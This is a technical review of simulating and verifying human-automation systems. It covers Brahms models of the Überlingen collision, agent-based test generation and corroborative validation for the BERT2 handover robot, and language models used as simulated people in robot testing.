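*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) describes the Brahms Generalized Überlingen Model. Its agents are the pilots, the controllers and an assistant in Zurich. Its objects include the three aircraft, their flight computers and TCAS, and the radar, radios, telephones and paper strips on which controllers keep each flight's plan. Its geography includes airports, flight routes and individual workstations. A controller therefore needs time to move between workstations and can read only the display in front of him. When one controller takes a break, the other takes on the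 duties of both.

The researchers first made a version in which everybody followed procedure and all the equipment worked. They then added the irregularities of that night as settings, which a user can change without rewriting any agent's rules. The main ones are:

- one controller or two;
- TCAS on or off;
- whether the Tupolev's pilot obeys TCAS;
- whether the full radar and visual alert are working;
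- whether the Airbus arrives;
- whether the telephones work.

Six settings with two values each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The setting for obeying TCAS has no effect when TCAS is off, which leaves 48 distinct combinations, including the one that occurred at Überlingen.

### Changing a role or a procedure

Clancey and colleagues ran ten of the 48 combinations, with the Tupolev and the Boeing always on a collision course. They also ran the model without controllers or TCAS, to confirm that the aircraft would then collide.

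| Controllers | Radar and visual alert | Telephones | Tupolev's pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Working | Working or not | Obeys TCAS | No collision; a controller acts early |
| Two | Degraded | Not working | Obeys TCAS or not | No collision; a controller acts early |
| One | Working | Working or not | Obeys TCAS | No collision; the controller acts in time |
| One | Degraded | Working or not | Obeys TCAS | No collision; the pilot is already following TCAS when the controller speaks |
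| One | Degraded | Not working | Has no TCAS | Collision |
| One | Degraded | Not working | Ignores TCAS | Depends on when the controller speaks |

The clearest result is that adding the second controller prevented the collision, even with degraded radar, no telephones and a pilot who ignored TCAS. No other setting changed, so the difference is due to the extra person.

The evidence about obeying TCAS is less direct. When the modelled pilot obeyed, he had begun to follow TCAS before the controller spoke. The real crew were in a harder position because they had started to descend and would have had to reverse. Before running the model, the researchers had wondered whether a reversal would come too late, but these runs do not show whether it would.

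They also remark that working telephones "predictably prevented the collision". The table does not support this. In the one run with a single controller, working telephones and no visual alert, the controller still spoke only after TCAS had issued its instruction, and the aircraft stayed apart because the pilot obeyed TCAS. The Airbus was present in all ten combinations, so the table also can't show how much its arrival mattered. The table gives only one outcome per combination, which is weak evidence. According to a note to the table, the controller's instruction did prevent the collision in other runs without TCAS.

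### Ten runs of the same night

Brahms picks some durations at random, so a phone call or a conversation with the assistant may take a little longer in one run than in the next. The researchers ran the Überlingen combination ten times and counted any crossing with less than 100 feet of vertical separation as a collision.

| When the controller told the Tupolev to descend | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
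| Before the traffic advisory | 3 | No collision; TCAS allows for the descent and tells the Boeing to climb |
| Between the two advisories | 5 | Two collisions, two misses by just over 100 feet, one by more than 200 |
| About ten seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | The Tupolev stays level while the Boeing descends, and they miss by more than 600 feet |

A rough calculation explains why seconds matter. Suppose that both aircraft start at the same height and descend at 30 feet a second, a rate that appears in the NASA report. If one starts *d* seconds before the other, the vertical gap between them is

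30*d* feet

The gap between the aircraft is less than 100 feet whenever their descents start within about 3.3 seconds of each other. In both collisions, the Tupolev's pilot switched off the autopilot just as the resolution advisory sounded. In the two narrowest misses, he began descending four or five seconds after the advisory. If the controller had spoken slightly earlier or later, he would have prevented the accident without knowing it.

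Clancey (2014), in *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems*, notes that no Brahms model in two decades had been as sensitive to timing as the Überlingen model. He attributes the vulnerability to a gap in the design of the work system. TCAS can allow for a descent that has begun, but it takes no account of what people are saying to each other, so it cannot allow for a descent that a controller has just ordered.

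The safe outcome after a late instruction is the least reliable of the three. It occurs because the modelled pilot ignores TCAS and flies level. The real crew might have argued a little longer and then climbed, or they might have descended at once. The model can't represent that argument because it treats each crew as a single pilot.

### Searching the possible timings

An event that happens in one run in ten has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten random runs. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues therefore turned the Brahms simulator itself into a model checker.

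The Java framework that exports Brahms models was unsuitable for this one because it supported only some features of the language, and storing the state of so many agents and objects would have taken too much memory. The researchers instead added a scheduler to the simulator. The scheduler records every point where an activity's duration could vary and reruns the model until it has tried each combination. This is called stateless model checking because the program does not store the states it has visited.

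The method needs little memory and no translation, so it covers everything the Brahms simulator can run. But without a list of visited states, the program cannot detect when two runs have reached the same situation, so it explores what follows both times. SPIN detects such repetition and avoided this extra work in the Robot House study.

Related work on the formal semantics also uncovered a fault in the simulator. Brahms was meant to choose arbitrarily among available workframes, but it ordered them by when they had become available, so the developers changed the program.

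The search was meant to answer three questions:

- When, relative to the other two flights, can the Airbus's arrival lead to a collision?
- Does a collision always happen in that period?
- Do interruptions keep the controller from important work such as watching the radar, which would suggest that he is overloaded?

Rungta and colleagues report results for the first two questions. About a third of the runs they generated ended in a collision, though they don't say how many runs there were. In the notation used for AJPF, □ ¬collision is false because some runs end in a collision, and ◇ collision is false because others don't.

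The controller gave up on the telephone and asked the Airbus's pilots to call the tower themselves. He did this before the traffic advisory on the night of the collision, but always after the resolution advisory in the ten simulations. The search also found runs with the real order. In some of them he then noticed the conflict and resolved it, and in others the aircraft still collided. So the Airbus could contribute to the accident even if the controller had finished dealing with it before the first TCAS warning.

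This comparison shows that ten random runs were too few to find the sequence, but it does not prove that a search is better than simulation, since a few hundred runs might have found it too.

### What the search cost

Each run took about 15 minutes, so one computer running them one at a time could complete 96 a day. The researchers estimated that generating every possible run would take a few weeks. That seems optimistic, because two activities with 100 possible durations each, in whole seconds, already give 10,000 combinations, or 104 days of computing, and the model has many more activities than that.

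To save time, they used the same shortcut that the Java framework offers and tried only the shortest, median and longest duration of each activity. Even then, ten independent activities would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs and take more than a year and a half. The shortcut also suits this accident poorly, because some activities vary by a few hundred seconds, while the dangerous period lasts only about seven by the calculation above. A step from the median to the longest duration can miss that period entirely. Combining several activities fills some of the gaps, but a model checked in this way could still contain a collision that does not occur in any of the runs.

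The search gives a very short phone call the same weight as one of median length, while real calls may cluster around the middle, so a collision in a third of the runs does not mean a one-in-three chance of a collision. The researchers planned to export the results to PRISM to check probabilistic properties, but they would first need to know how often each duration occurs.

Only durations varied in the model. Every change of belief or fact was certain, so nobody misheard an instruction or misread a display. The researchers left such errors to future work.

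### Modelling an accident after it has happened

The modellers already knew the outcome, and they took their model's settings from the causes listed in the investigators' report. A search of such a model can find new orderings of known events, but not a cause that the report overlooked.

Some of the researchers' conclusions also come from the accident report, not the search. Rungta and colleagues attribute the collisions to the distracted controller, the missing alert and the absent colleague. These were the same in every run of the search, so only the comparison between combinations can test their effect. The researchers also blame Skyguide, the company that ran the centre, for tolerating a night shift with nobody supervising. They may well be right, but the model contains no explicit organisational rules and leaves out what the supervisor and the engineers could have said to the controllers.

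Clancey and colleagues left out other actions that might have changed the outcome. The modelled controller cannot put the Airbus into a holding pattern while he deals with the other two aircraft. The Karlsruhe controller cannot warn the crews on the emergency frequency, because the rules forbade it. The investigators thought such a warning would very probably have failed, but a model meant to reveal how people behave in an emergency should probably let them break a rule to try to prevent a collision.

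The model's central idea, that a controller and TCAS might give opposite instructions, is less open to the objection of hindsight, because people had good reason to consider this before July 2002. In 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other did not, and four similar near misses had occurred in Europe. Engineers had also proposed that TCAS be able to reverse its advice. According to Eurocontrol, this would have prevented the Überlingen collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction and the Tupolev had continued to descend. But the people who certified TCAS had modelled only the aircraft and the equipment. Adding even a crude controller, who may say "climb" or "descend" at any moment, would have exposed the conflict.

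Validating the model is harder because the modellers had no observations of how Zurich's controllers normally worked. They estimated many durations and adjusted the model until it resembled the accident. One adjustment affects when the controller notices the conflict, which is critical to the outcome. The model groups 11 other flights into a single activity, "handling other flights", during which he would have seen nothing. The modellers therefore added a rule that he notices the conflict if he is at the main workstation when TCAS issues its traffic advisory. This puts many of his instructions in the dangerous interval between the two advisories. The simulated aircraft also descend exactly as the real ones did, and Rungta and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees a collision when the timing matches.

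A simulated collision is poor evidence that the model is right, because the modellers built it to produce one. The danger of both aircraft starting to descend at the same time is more credible, since it follows from simple geometry and how TCAS works. The share of runs that end in a collision depends much more on the estimated durations and the added rule. Applying the model to the Japanese near miss, without adjusting it first, would be a better test.

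### Later scenarios

NASA extended the approach to other cases. *Ensuring Aviation Safety*, the abstract of a talk by Rungta, lists three: the Air France 447 accident; an "optimized profile descent", in which an aircraft comes down in one smooth glide instead of in steps; and go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. The abstract gives no results. Hunter and colleagues checked the Air France model, with a pilot who could always correct the stall.

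The other two scenarios are ordinary manoeuvres, so a modeller has no accident report that lists what went wrong. They are therefore a fairer test of whether the method can find a dangerous interaction before it causes a fatal accident. Airlines also perform these manoeuvres often enough for researchers to measure how long pilots and controllers take, which nobody could do at Zurich on the night of the collision.

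## Using agents to generate tests for robot software

Everything in the Überlingen study was a model, including TCAS. Engineers building a robot usually also have its control program, which they can run in a simulator alongside a simulated person. They then have to decide what the person does. If the person acts at random, they rarely get far enough into a joint task to exercise much of the program. If an engineer scripts the person's actions, the tests include only what the engineer thought of.

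BDI agents can also write these scripts, by producing sequences of human actions that the robot's real control code has to respond to. The results then apply to the program itself rather than to a model of it, although the robot's body, its sensors and the person are still simulated. However, each test covers a single run, so passing any number of tests does not prove anything about untested runs.

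As far as Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder knew, their 2016 paper *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* was the first to generate tests from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their robot, BERT2, is a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person assemble a table.

### Handing over a table leg

The table has four legs, and the robot hands them over one at a time:

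1. The person asks for a leg.
2. The robot picks one up, holds it out and signals to her to take it.
3. She says that she is ready.
4. The robot reads three sensors, which detect whether she is holding the leg, whether her hand is near it and whether she is looking at it.
5. If all three indicate that she is ready, the robot lets go. Otherwise it keeps the leg and discards it.

The robot gives up if a command or a sensor reading takes too long, and the person may get bored and abandon the handover.

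The control program is a ROS node with 264 Python statements. It ran in Gazebo, a simulator that includes gravity and collisions. The simulated sensors are sometimes wrong, for instance because the leg wobbles in the robot's hand or something blocks the view of the person's head.

### From a belief to a movement

The test generator consists of three agents written in AgentSpeak. One represents the person and another is a simplified copy of the robot's program. The third, the "meta" agent, controls the person by giving her beliefs. A test of one successful handover takes shape as follows:

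1. The meta agent gives the human agent four beliefs. These lead it to ask for a leg, wait for the robot, position its head and hand, and say that it is ready.
2. The human agent's first plan sends the robot-code agent the belief that somebody wants a leg. The robot-code agent stops waiting and adopts its plan for grabbing one. The two agents continue like this to the end of the handover.
3. The generator records the human agent's actions in order. This list is an abstract test, because it contains no times or positions.
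4. A second program fills in the times and positions by drawing them at random from permitted ranges.
5. The simulated person carries out the test in Gazebo, and the real Python program controls the robot. The robot-code agent plays no further part.

Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder's *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016) shows part of an example test before and after the fourth step.

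| Abstract action | Concrete action |
|---|---|
| Ask for a leg | Speak the first command for 5 seconds |
| Wait for the robot's signal | Wait for at most 60 seconds |
| Say "ready" | Speak the second command for 2 seconds |
| Look at the leg | Move the head to a distance and an angle drawn from set ranges |

The test controls the person, and the simulation generates the sensor readings. When she turns her head, the simulated gaze sensor estimates, perhaps wrongly, whether she is looking at the leg and sends the result to the program. Feeding readings straight into the program would be simpler, but it could easily create situations that never occur in practice.

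Monitors check the requirements while the program runs. Each monitor is a small state machine that starts when a particular event occurs. The monitor for releasing a leg starts when all three sensors indicate that the person is ready, and it records a failure if the robot doesn't let go in time. If the event that starts a monitor never occurs, the monitor records that the test did not check the requirement.

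The researchers also measured three kinds of coverage. Code coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran. Assertion coverage records which monitors started, and cross-product coverage which combinations of human and robot behaviour occurred, such as the person getting bored and the robot discarding the leg. In the full method, the meta agent uses coverage to choose the beliefs for the next run and stops when coverage is high enough or it has nothing left to try. In this first study, however, the researchers chose which beliefs to vary, and software ran the combinations.

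### What the first tests found

According to the paper, the agents could produce 32,768 abstract tests. This equals 4 × 2 × 8⁴, which fits a person who asks for one to four legs, gets bored or doesn't, and produces one of eight combinations of sensor readings for each leg. The researchers generated 130 of these tests, or about 0.4%. They turned 128 into one concrete test each and the other two into five each, for a total of 138 concrete tests. They added 30 tests built from random sequences of actions. Each test could last up to five minutes.

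| Requirement | 138 agent-based tests (passed / failed / not checked) | 30 random tests (passed / failed / not checked) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the leg if all three sensors indicate that the person is ready | 90 / 1 / 47 | 0 / 0 / 30 |
| Keep hold of it if any sensor indicates that she is not | 100 / 0 / 38 | 0 / 0 / 30 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 138 / 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 30 |
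| Keep every joint below 0.25 radians a second | 138 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 / 0 |

The first requirement failed only once, when a release came too late. A more serious problem emerged with the third requirement, because the program did nothing to stop the robot from closing its gripper while the person's hand was close to it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggested tracking the hand and stopping the gripper when necessary. The monitor found this hazard by checking the robot's behaviour against a written requirement. Code coverage could not have revealed it, because coverage only measures which existing lines run, and the fault was a missing safeguard.

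The counts for this requirement do not add up if each test counts once, because there are 138 passes and 12 failures but only 138 tests. A monitor may start several times in a test, so some tests could have both passed and failed. A mistake seems more likely, and the intended figure was probably 126 passes. The other 2016 paper repeats these numbers alongside results for three more sets of tests, and in those three sets the passes, failures and unchecked tests for this requirement add up correctly.

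The table is also a poor comparison of agent-generated and random tests, because the researchers built the 30 random tests so that the person never asked for a leg. The robot waited until it timed out, so the first three monitors were never triggered. Such tests are useful for checking that the program handles a person who ignores the procedure, but they cannot show how well random testing finds faults in a handover.

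Even with the agents, only one of the 138 tests was a complete success, in which the person asked for all four legs and the robot found her ready every time. If the eight combinations of readings were equally likely, four good handovers in a row would occur once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts, and sensor errors make them even rarer. Somebody therefore has to steer the tests towards such cases.

### Learning which beliefs to set

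In the second 2016 paper, Araiza-Illan and colleagues automated the choice of beliefs. The meta agent could choose from 38 beliefs: four for the number of legs, two for being bored or not, and 32 for the sensor readings. These have 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) subsets, most of which are useless because they do not take the person through the procedure in the right order.

The researchers used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which choice is best in each situation. Here the choice is which belief *b* to add, and the situation is the plan *p* that an agent has just used. After each run, the program updates its estimate of how valuable that choice was:

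Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

The reward *r* depends on how many of the agents' plans the run used, out of 48 for the human agent and 12 for the robot-code agent. It was 100 for the best coverage, 5 or 1 for nearly the best, and −100 for poor coverage. The learning rate α sets how much each run changes the estimate, and γ, here 0.1, is the weight given to later rewards.

The estimates settled after about 300 runs, which took three hours, and the best choices produced 134 tests. The fact that the estimates settled is weak evidence that these choices were the best available, because the researchers reduced α by 10% at every iteration. After 100 iterations it was about 0.000003, so the estimates would have stopped changing whether or not they were right.

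This study also included a fairer baseline of 100 tests, built by drawing at random from the simulated person's ten possible commands.

| | Beliefs chosen by hand (138 tests) | Beliefs chosen at random (100) | Learned beliefs (134) | Random actions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that checked "release if ready" | 91 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Tests that checked "keep hold if not ready" | 100 | 73 | 94 | 18 |
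| Tests that checked the hand-closing requirement | 138 | 99 | 132 | 36 |
| Tests in which the hand closed too near the person | 12 | 10 | 11 | 20 |

All three ways of choosing beliefs produced tests that reached the highest code coverage, while random actions usually made no progress. Learning also saved the researchers from choosing beliefs themselves. But only 18% of the learned tests reached the point where the robot should release a leg, compared with 66% of those based on hand-picked beliefs. The reward counted plans, and a run can use many plans without a successful handover.

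More surprisingly, the last row shows that random actions exposed the hand-closing hazard more often than any of the agent-based methods, in 20 of the 36 tests that checked for it. A likely reason is that the human agent follows the procedure and seldom has its hand near the gripper at the wrong moment, while a person acting at random may put a hand there at any time. Agents are good at reaching the later stages of a task, but the people most at risk may be those who don't follow the procedure.

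Testers can also score tests directly by how dangerous they are. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), an overview of software testing in robotics, describes generators that use evolutionary algorithms. These give a scenario a high score if the robot gets blocked, collides or breaks a limit, such as a speed of 0.8 metres a second, and use the scores to guide the search for further scenarios. A search that scored tests by the distance between the hand and the closing gripper would probably have found BERT2's hazard more often than one that counted plans.

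### Agents compared with automata

Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder's *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) compares BDI agents with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An engineer models the person, the robot and the sensors as automata and writes a property such as "the robot reaches the table within a minute". The model checker UPPAAL searches for a run that satisfies this property. The engineer then removes the robot's part of the run, leaving a script for the robot's surroundings. The method uses the model checker to generate tests, not to prove anything about the program.

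The experiments used a slightly modified version of the table task and a new home-care task. In the home-care task, a TIAGo robot helps a person with limited mobility by fetching food, clearing the table, and checking the fridge and the sink. A small dog lives in the flat, and an agent or automaton controls whether the dog runs into the robot. The robot's program, again a ROS node in Python, should stop the robot if anything comes within 20 cm.

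Building the agents took less work. The times are for a roboticist with similar training in both tools.

| | Table: automata | Table: agents | Home care: automata | Home care: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling time | 10.5 hours | 6 hours | 5.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Lines of code | 725 | 348 | 722 | 131 |
| Time to generate one test | 0.001 to 33 s | 5 s | 0.001 to 2.8 s | 1 s |

The difference in generation time hardly matters, since a single simulation may take five minutes or more. Writing the properties takes more effort. The researchers wrote 91 of them by hand for the table task, and each required a good understanding of temporal logic and the automata. With agents, they specified sets of beliefs instead, which they found more intuitive. They accept that these programs are small and that they need to repeat the comparison on industrial ones.

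The agents' tests covered 92% of the code in the table task and 86% in home care. They reached maximum coverage sooner than the other tests in the table task, and their final coverage in home care was slightly higher. The researchers sorted the about 6,500 possible combinations of human and robot behaviour in the table task into 14 groups. Both kinds of model produced tests in every group, while the random tests missed three. For example, in 24 tests from each kind of model, but in none of the random tests, the person asked for four legs and the robot found her ready at least once.

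The number of failed tests gives a less tidy picture.

| Requirement | Random actions | Automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table assembly (160 tests per method)** | | | |
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release it if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of it if she is not | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when she is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |
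| **Home care (50 tests per method)** | | | |
| Bring food from the fridge to the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Wait at the charging point when idle | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Stay below 0.25 metres a second | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Do not stand still elsewhere for long | 36 | 46 | 38 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only they revealed a violation of the requirement to keep hold of the leg. This conclusion rests on two of the 160 BDI tests. If each BDI test has a 2 in 160 chance of revealing the failure, another set of 160 would miss it about 13% of the time, so the automata-based tests may have missed it by chance.

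The researchers also say that the first three requirements all failed because the robot sometimes doesn't decide in time. All three methods found both problems in the table task, the late decision and the closing hand. In home care, one problem affected most of the results. When the dog ran into the robot, the robot fell over and could not finish that task or any later one. The speed failures had a different cause, which was that nothing in the program limited the speed of the robot's base. All three methods found both of these problems too.

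The comparison supports the claim that tests generated with agents get at least as far into a task as those generated with automata, for about half the modelling effort. It gives little evidence that agents find faults the other methods miss. A tester with limited time would do well to combine agents that follow the procedure with simulated people who act at random.

### Agents that run during the simulation

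In all three 2016 studies, the agents run only before the simulation starts. The human agent reacts to a model of the robot's code, the robot-code agent, and this produces a script that the simulated person follows. The person can wait for a signal, but if the real program does something that the robot-code agent did not, she cannot form a new belief about it or change her plan. The researchers wanted to run the agents during the simulation so that the person could respond to the actual robot.

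For this to work, the simulator has to run BDI agents without distorting their timing. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, studied this problem with agents that control drones. They connected the BDI language JaKtA to a simulator called Alchemist, so that developers can test the same agent code that they will later deploy. In a discrete event simulation, the clock jumps from one event to the next, much as it does in Brahms. The designer has to decide how much of an agent's reasoning counts as one event. Baiardi and colleagues compared three options:

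- in each step, every agent completes a whole cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting;
- each agent completes its cycle as one event, but different agents do so at different times;
- sensing, deliberating and acting are separate events, so one agent can act while another is still deliberating.

In their test, a leader drone flew in a circle with a radius of 5 metres, and 16 followers had to form a ring around it. The researchers ran each configuration 100 times with different random seeds. With the first option, the followers kept their formation almost perfectly. With the third, they lost it at one reasoning cycle a second, but two cycles a second were enough unless the drones' timing varied too much. The second option worked as well as the first when all the drones kept the same rhythm, and less well when their rhythms drifted apart.

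The researchers then ran the same agent code outside the simulator, with each agent as a separate thread on a desktop computer. The formation failed there, as it had in simulation under the third option. A developer who had used only the coarsest simulation would have approved a program that did not work. Baiardi and colleagues deliberately wrote a simple program that depended on synchronised agents, so the experiment shows that this kind of error can happen but not how common it is. They have not tested the program on real drones.

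The study includes no people, but its findings about timing apply to them too. An operator may give an order after a robot has sensed its surroundings and before it acts. The first option rules this out, as do the AJPF checks, which simplify by treating reasoning as instantaneous. With the third option, an agent representing the operator could interrupt at that moment.

Baiardi and colleagues also explain that, for a simulation to be repeatable, the agents must get the time and all their random numbers from the simulator. Two runs with the same seed then produce the same events in the same order. The tests of BERT2 only partly meet this condition. The generator uses each test's number as the seed, so it can reproduce the person's speech and movements exactly. But the ROS nodes run concurrently, and small differences in when their messages arrive could change what the robot does.

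### Language models in the role of the person

More recently, researchers have used language models to decide what simulated people do. *SocRATES* (2024) presents software that turns a short description of an encounter into a detailed scenario with moving pedestrians, and uses the software to compare three navigation programs. *GROVE* (2026) also generates pedestrians from text, with separate modules for their long-term behaviour, routes and encounters with the robot.

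Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, come closest to the BERT2 studies. They worked with the manufacturer PAL Robotics on a wheeled robot that moves goods, and ran its navigation software in Gazebo. The language model, GPT-4.1, receives a labelled map of a warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that it should try to make the robot violate. Like the BDI method, it works from the general to the particular. It describes a scenario, gives two people tasks such as sorting packages, plots their paths and checks the result. Separate software moves the people and makes them react to the robot and each other. After each run, the language model receives everyone's positions and revises the paths, up to four times per scenario.

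The researchers compared this method with the same language model without feedback or memory of earlier scenarios. With feedback, people got closer to the robot on all five routes. On a route that passes close to boxes, the average number of times the robot ran into somebody rose from 0.7 to 8. This count matters more than distance, because a person can reduce the distance by walking up to a robot that is behaving perfectly. Feedback had much less effect on delays, which lengthened the robot's journeys by only 2% to 7%.

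In the collision tests, feedback also made the movements of the people and the robot less varied on every route. Wu and colleagues report that the unguided tests sometimes revealed rare cases that the guided ones missed. The random tests of BERT2 had a similar advantage in finding the hand-closing hazard.

Neither approach has strong evidence of realism. The 2016 papers call the BDI agents "human-like" because the agents reason from beliefs to plans, but don't compare their behaviour with that of real people. Wu and colleagues say that the language model makes the simulated people more realistic, but they measured violations and variety, not realism. They also recommend that an expert check the scenarios for invented or impossible details.

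*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did compare simulated people with real ones. It used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate residents who each have a personality and plan their own day, so that a household robot could learn to help them. Six volunteers described their personalities and recorded their intentions for five days. *COOPERA* gave the descriptions to the model and compared its plans with the records. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the plans scored 0.81 against the records of the person described and 0.52 against somebody else's. Plans made without any description scored 0.55. In a separate study, 25 people picked out a simulated resident's behaviour from three options 76% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. *PACT* (2026) builds on this method, using ten simulated people to test when a robot should ask questions.

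This is fair evidence that a language model can plan a believable day for a particular person. For a safety test, an engineer needs to know other things, such as how close people put their hands to a gripper and how fast they step back. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that the answers of people and language models diverged when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. It recommends validating a model against human responses for every new application. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) proposes comparing each simulated action with data on human behaviour and adjusting the actions that don't look human. The models in the studies by Wu and by Ma are now more than a year old, and newer ones may imitate people better, but engineers would still need to compare them with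 human data.

Tests generated by BDI agents are easier to repeat and explain than those generated by language models. A BDI agent with the same beliefs and plans produces the same abstract test each time, provided nothing in its program is random, and an engineer can trace each action to the belief that triggered it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Ma and colleagues set this randomness high so that the residents' days would differ. A tester can still save a scenario and replay it, as Wu and colleagues did when they ran selected scenarios 30 times each. Their results varied between runs, and the amount of variation depended on the route. A single pass after a software update is therefore weak evidence that the engineers have fixed a fault, however the test was generated.

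Replaying a saved scenario also fixes the simulated person's plan, so she cannot respond when the updated robot does something new. A language model that made her decisions during the test could respond, but it might decide differently in the next run even if the robot behaved the same. A BDI agent in a simulator that controls time and random numbers could respond to the robot and still repeat the test exactly, although it could choose only from the plans somebody had given it.

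## Checking the models against real human-robot teams

A proof about a modelled person applies to a real team only if the real people and robot do nothing that the model leaves out. To check this, engineers have to compare the model with the team, either in experiments before the robot is deployed or by monitoring the team afterwards.

### Three measurements of one handover

Webster, Western and colleagues (2019), in *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, made this comparison for BERT2, the robot that hands objects to a person assembling a table. They assessed the same requirements by model checking, by simulation and in experiments with volunteers. If the results disagreed, they looked for a mistake in a model, a requirement or a tool.

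The main measure was how often a handover succeeds, with a threshold of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research prototype. As in the 2016 tests, the robot should let go only if its gaze, location and pressure readings are all positive.

They wrote a model of about 300 lines for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. It covered only "typical use", so the modelled person never gets distracted and always looks, reaches and pulls correctly. They had no data on the sensors and guessed that each would be right 95% of the time. The simulations again ran the robot's real control code. For the experiments, they recruited ten adults, eight of whom had worked or studied in robotics. Each volunteer practised until three handovers in a row had succeeded, then did ten more that counted towards the results.

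| Method | Handovers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| PRISM, with guessed sensor errors | almost 100% |
| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 handovers to volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulations, after corrections | 87.8% |
| PRISM, after corrections | 88.0% |

Early simulations showed that the robot sometimes dropped the object before the person could take it, which could not happen in the PRISM model. The software monitor that checked the requirement had missed these cases too, because it started only when all three sensors were positive. The researchers made it start when the robot grasps the object, and then counted 20 failures in 100 simulations, all of them drops. To find out whether the real robot was as likely to drop the object, they had it pick the object up and carry it 100 times, and counted three drops.

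In the experiments with volunteers, 12 handovers failed. The robot dropped the object twice, the pressure sensor failed to register a pull seven times, and the motion-tracking system lost track of the object three times. The researchers then corrected the simulator. They gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, made the simulated tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings, and reduced the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1.

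The control program crashed in one of the 500 new simulations because it could not reach its motion planner in time and had no instructions for that situation. If this happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in a hundred trials with volunteers.

The PRISM model was harder to correct. When the researchers replaced their guesses with the measured sensor failures, the success rate stayed near 100%. The modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading had little effect. But the experiments had counted failures per handover, not per reading. Limiting each sensor to one reading reduced the success rate to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the crash lowered it to 88.0%. The corrected model was also smaller, with 15,623 states instead of 42,960.

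### What the agreement is worth

The last three figures in the table differ by only 0.2 percentage points, mainly because the researchers used the experimental results to adjust both models. PRISM's final figure is just the product of four success rates, three from the experiments and one from the simulations:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The agreement is therefore weak evidence that 88% is the true rate. With 88 successes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range still supports Webster and colleagues' conclusion that the robot meets the 60% threshold but not the 95% one. A harder test would be to use the corrected models to predict the success rate for untrained people before running the experiment.

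The disagreements were more useful, since they exposed the dropped objects, the crash and the misuse of the sensor data. But the corrected PRISM model still misrepresents the person. According to the recordings, the seven pressure failures happened when volunteers pulled more gently than usual. The model represents this as a faulty sensor and a perfectly reliable person. The success rate is the same, but it would not apply to people who pull differently. A robot that helps frail people would probably encounter gentle pulls more often, and an engineer who looked only at the model would not know why the robot failed.

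For the other requirements, the researchers reported results from each method without trying to make them agree. Several of the remaining differences concern the person:

- **Speed near the person.** The robot's hand must stay below 250 millimetres a second when it is within 10 cm of the person. It did so in all 90 experiments that tested this. None of the 500 simulations tested it, because the simulated person never came that close.
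- **Letting go when the person is ready.** The robot failed to do this in 10 of 98 experiments but in none of 446 simulations. In the experiments, the researchers judged from observation and video whether the volunteer was ready. The simulation's monitor counted the person as ready only if the sensors said so, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.
- **Keeping hold when the person is not ready.** No experiment tested this, because every volunteer was ready every time. PRISM gave a probability of 1, but for a person who always does the right thing.

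The last of these matters most for safety. In the first PRISM model, each sensor had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the person was ready. The revised model set this to zero because the experiments had shown no such errors, although the experiments had given them no opportunity to occur. If somebody were looking at the object and touching it but not yet taking its weight, one wrong pressure reading would be enough for the robot to let go. Under the original guess, that would happen about once in 20 readings.

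The 2016 tests may also have missed the hand-closing hazard because they covered only typical use. The robot met the related requirement in all 500 simulations and in the 25 experiments that tested it, though the developers may have fixed the program by then.

Other researchers have since used the approach on robot swarms. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues compare a formal model, two levels of simulation and real robots. They take the data for the formal model from the simulations, so the model is easy to trace to its source, but any mistake in the simulations will also affect it.

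### From hazards to formal requirements

The handover study defined "ready" in three different ways. PRISM used the modelled person's true state, the simulation used the sensors, and the experiments used human judgement. A more systematic way to write requirements might have exposed the inconsistency earlier. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tried one on a robot that helps people dress. The robot finds a garment, approaches the user and guides an arm into the sleeve, so it is in close contact with somebody who may move at any time.

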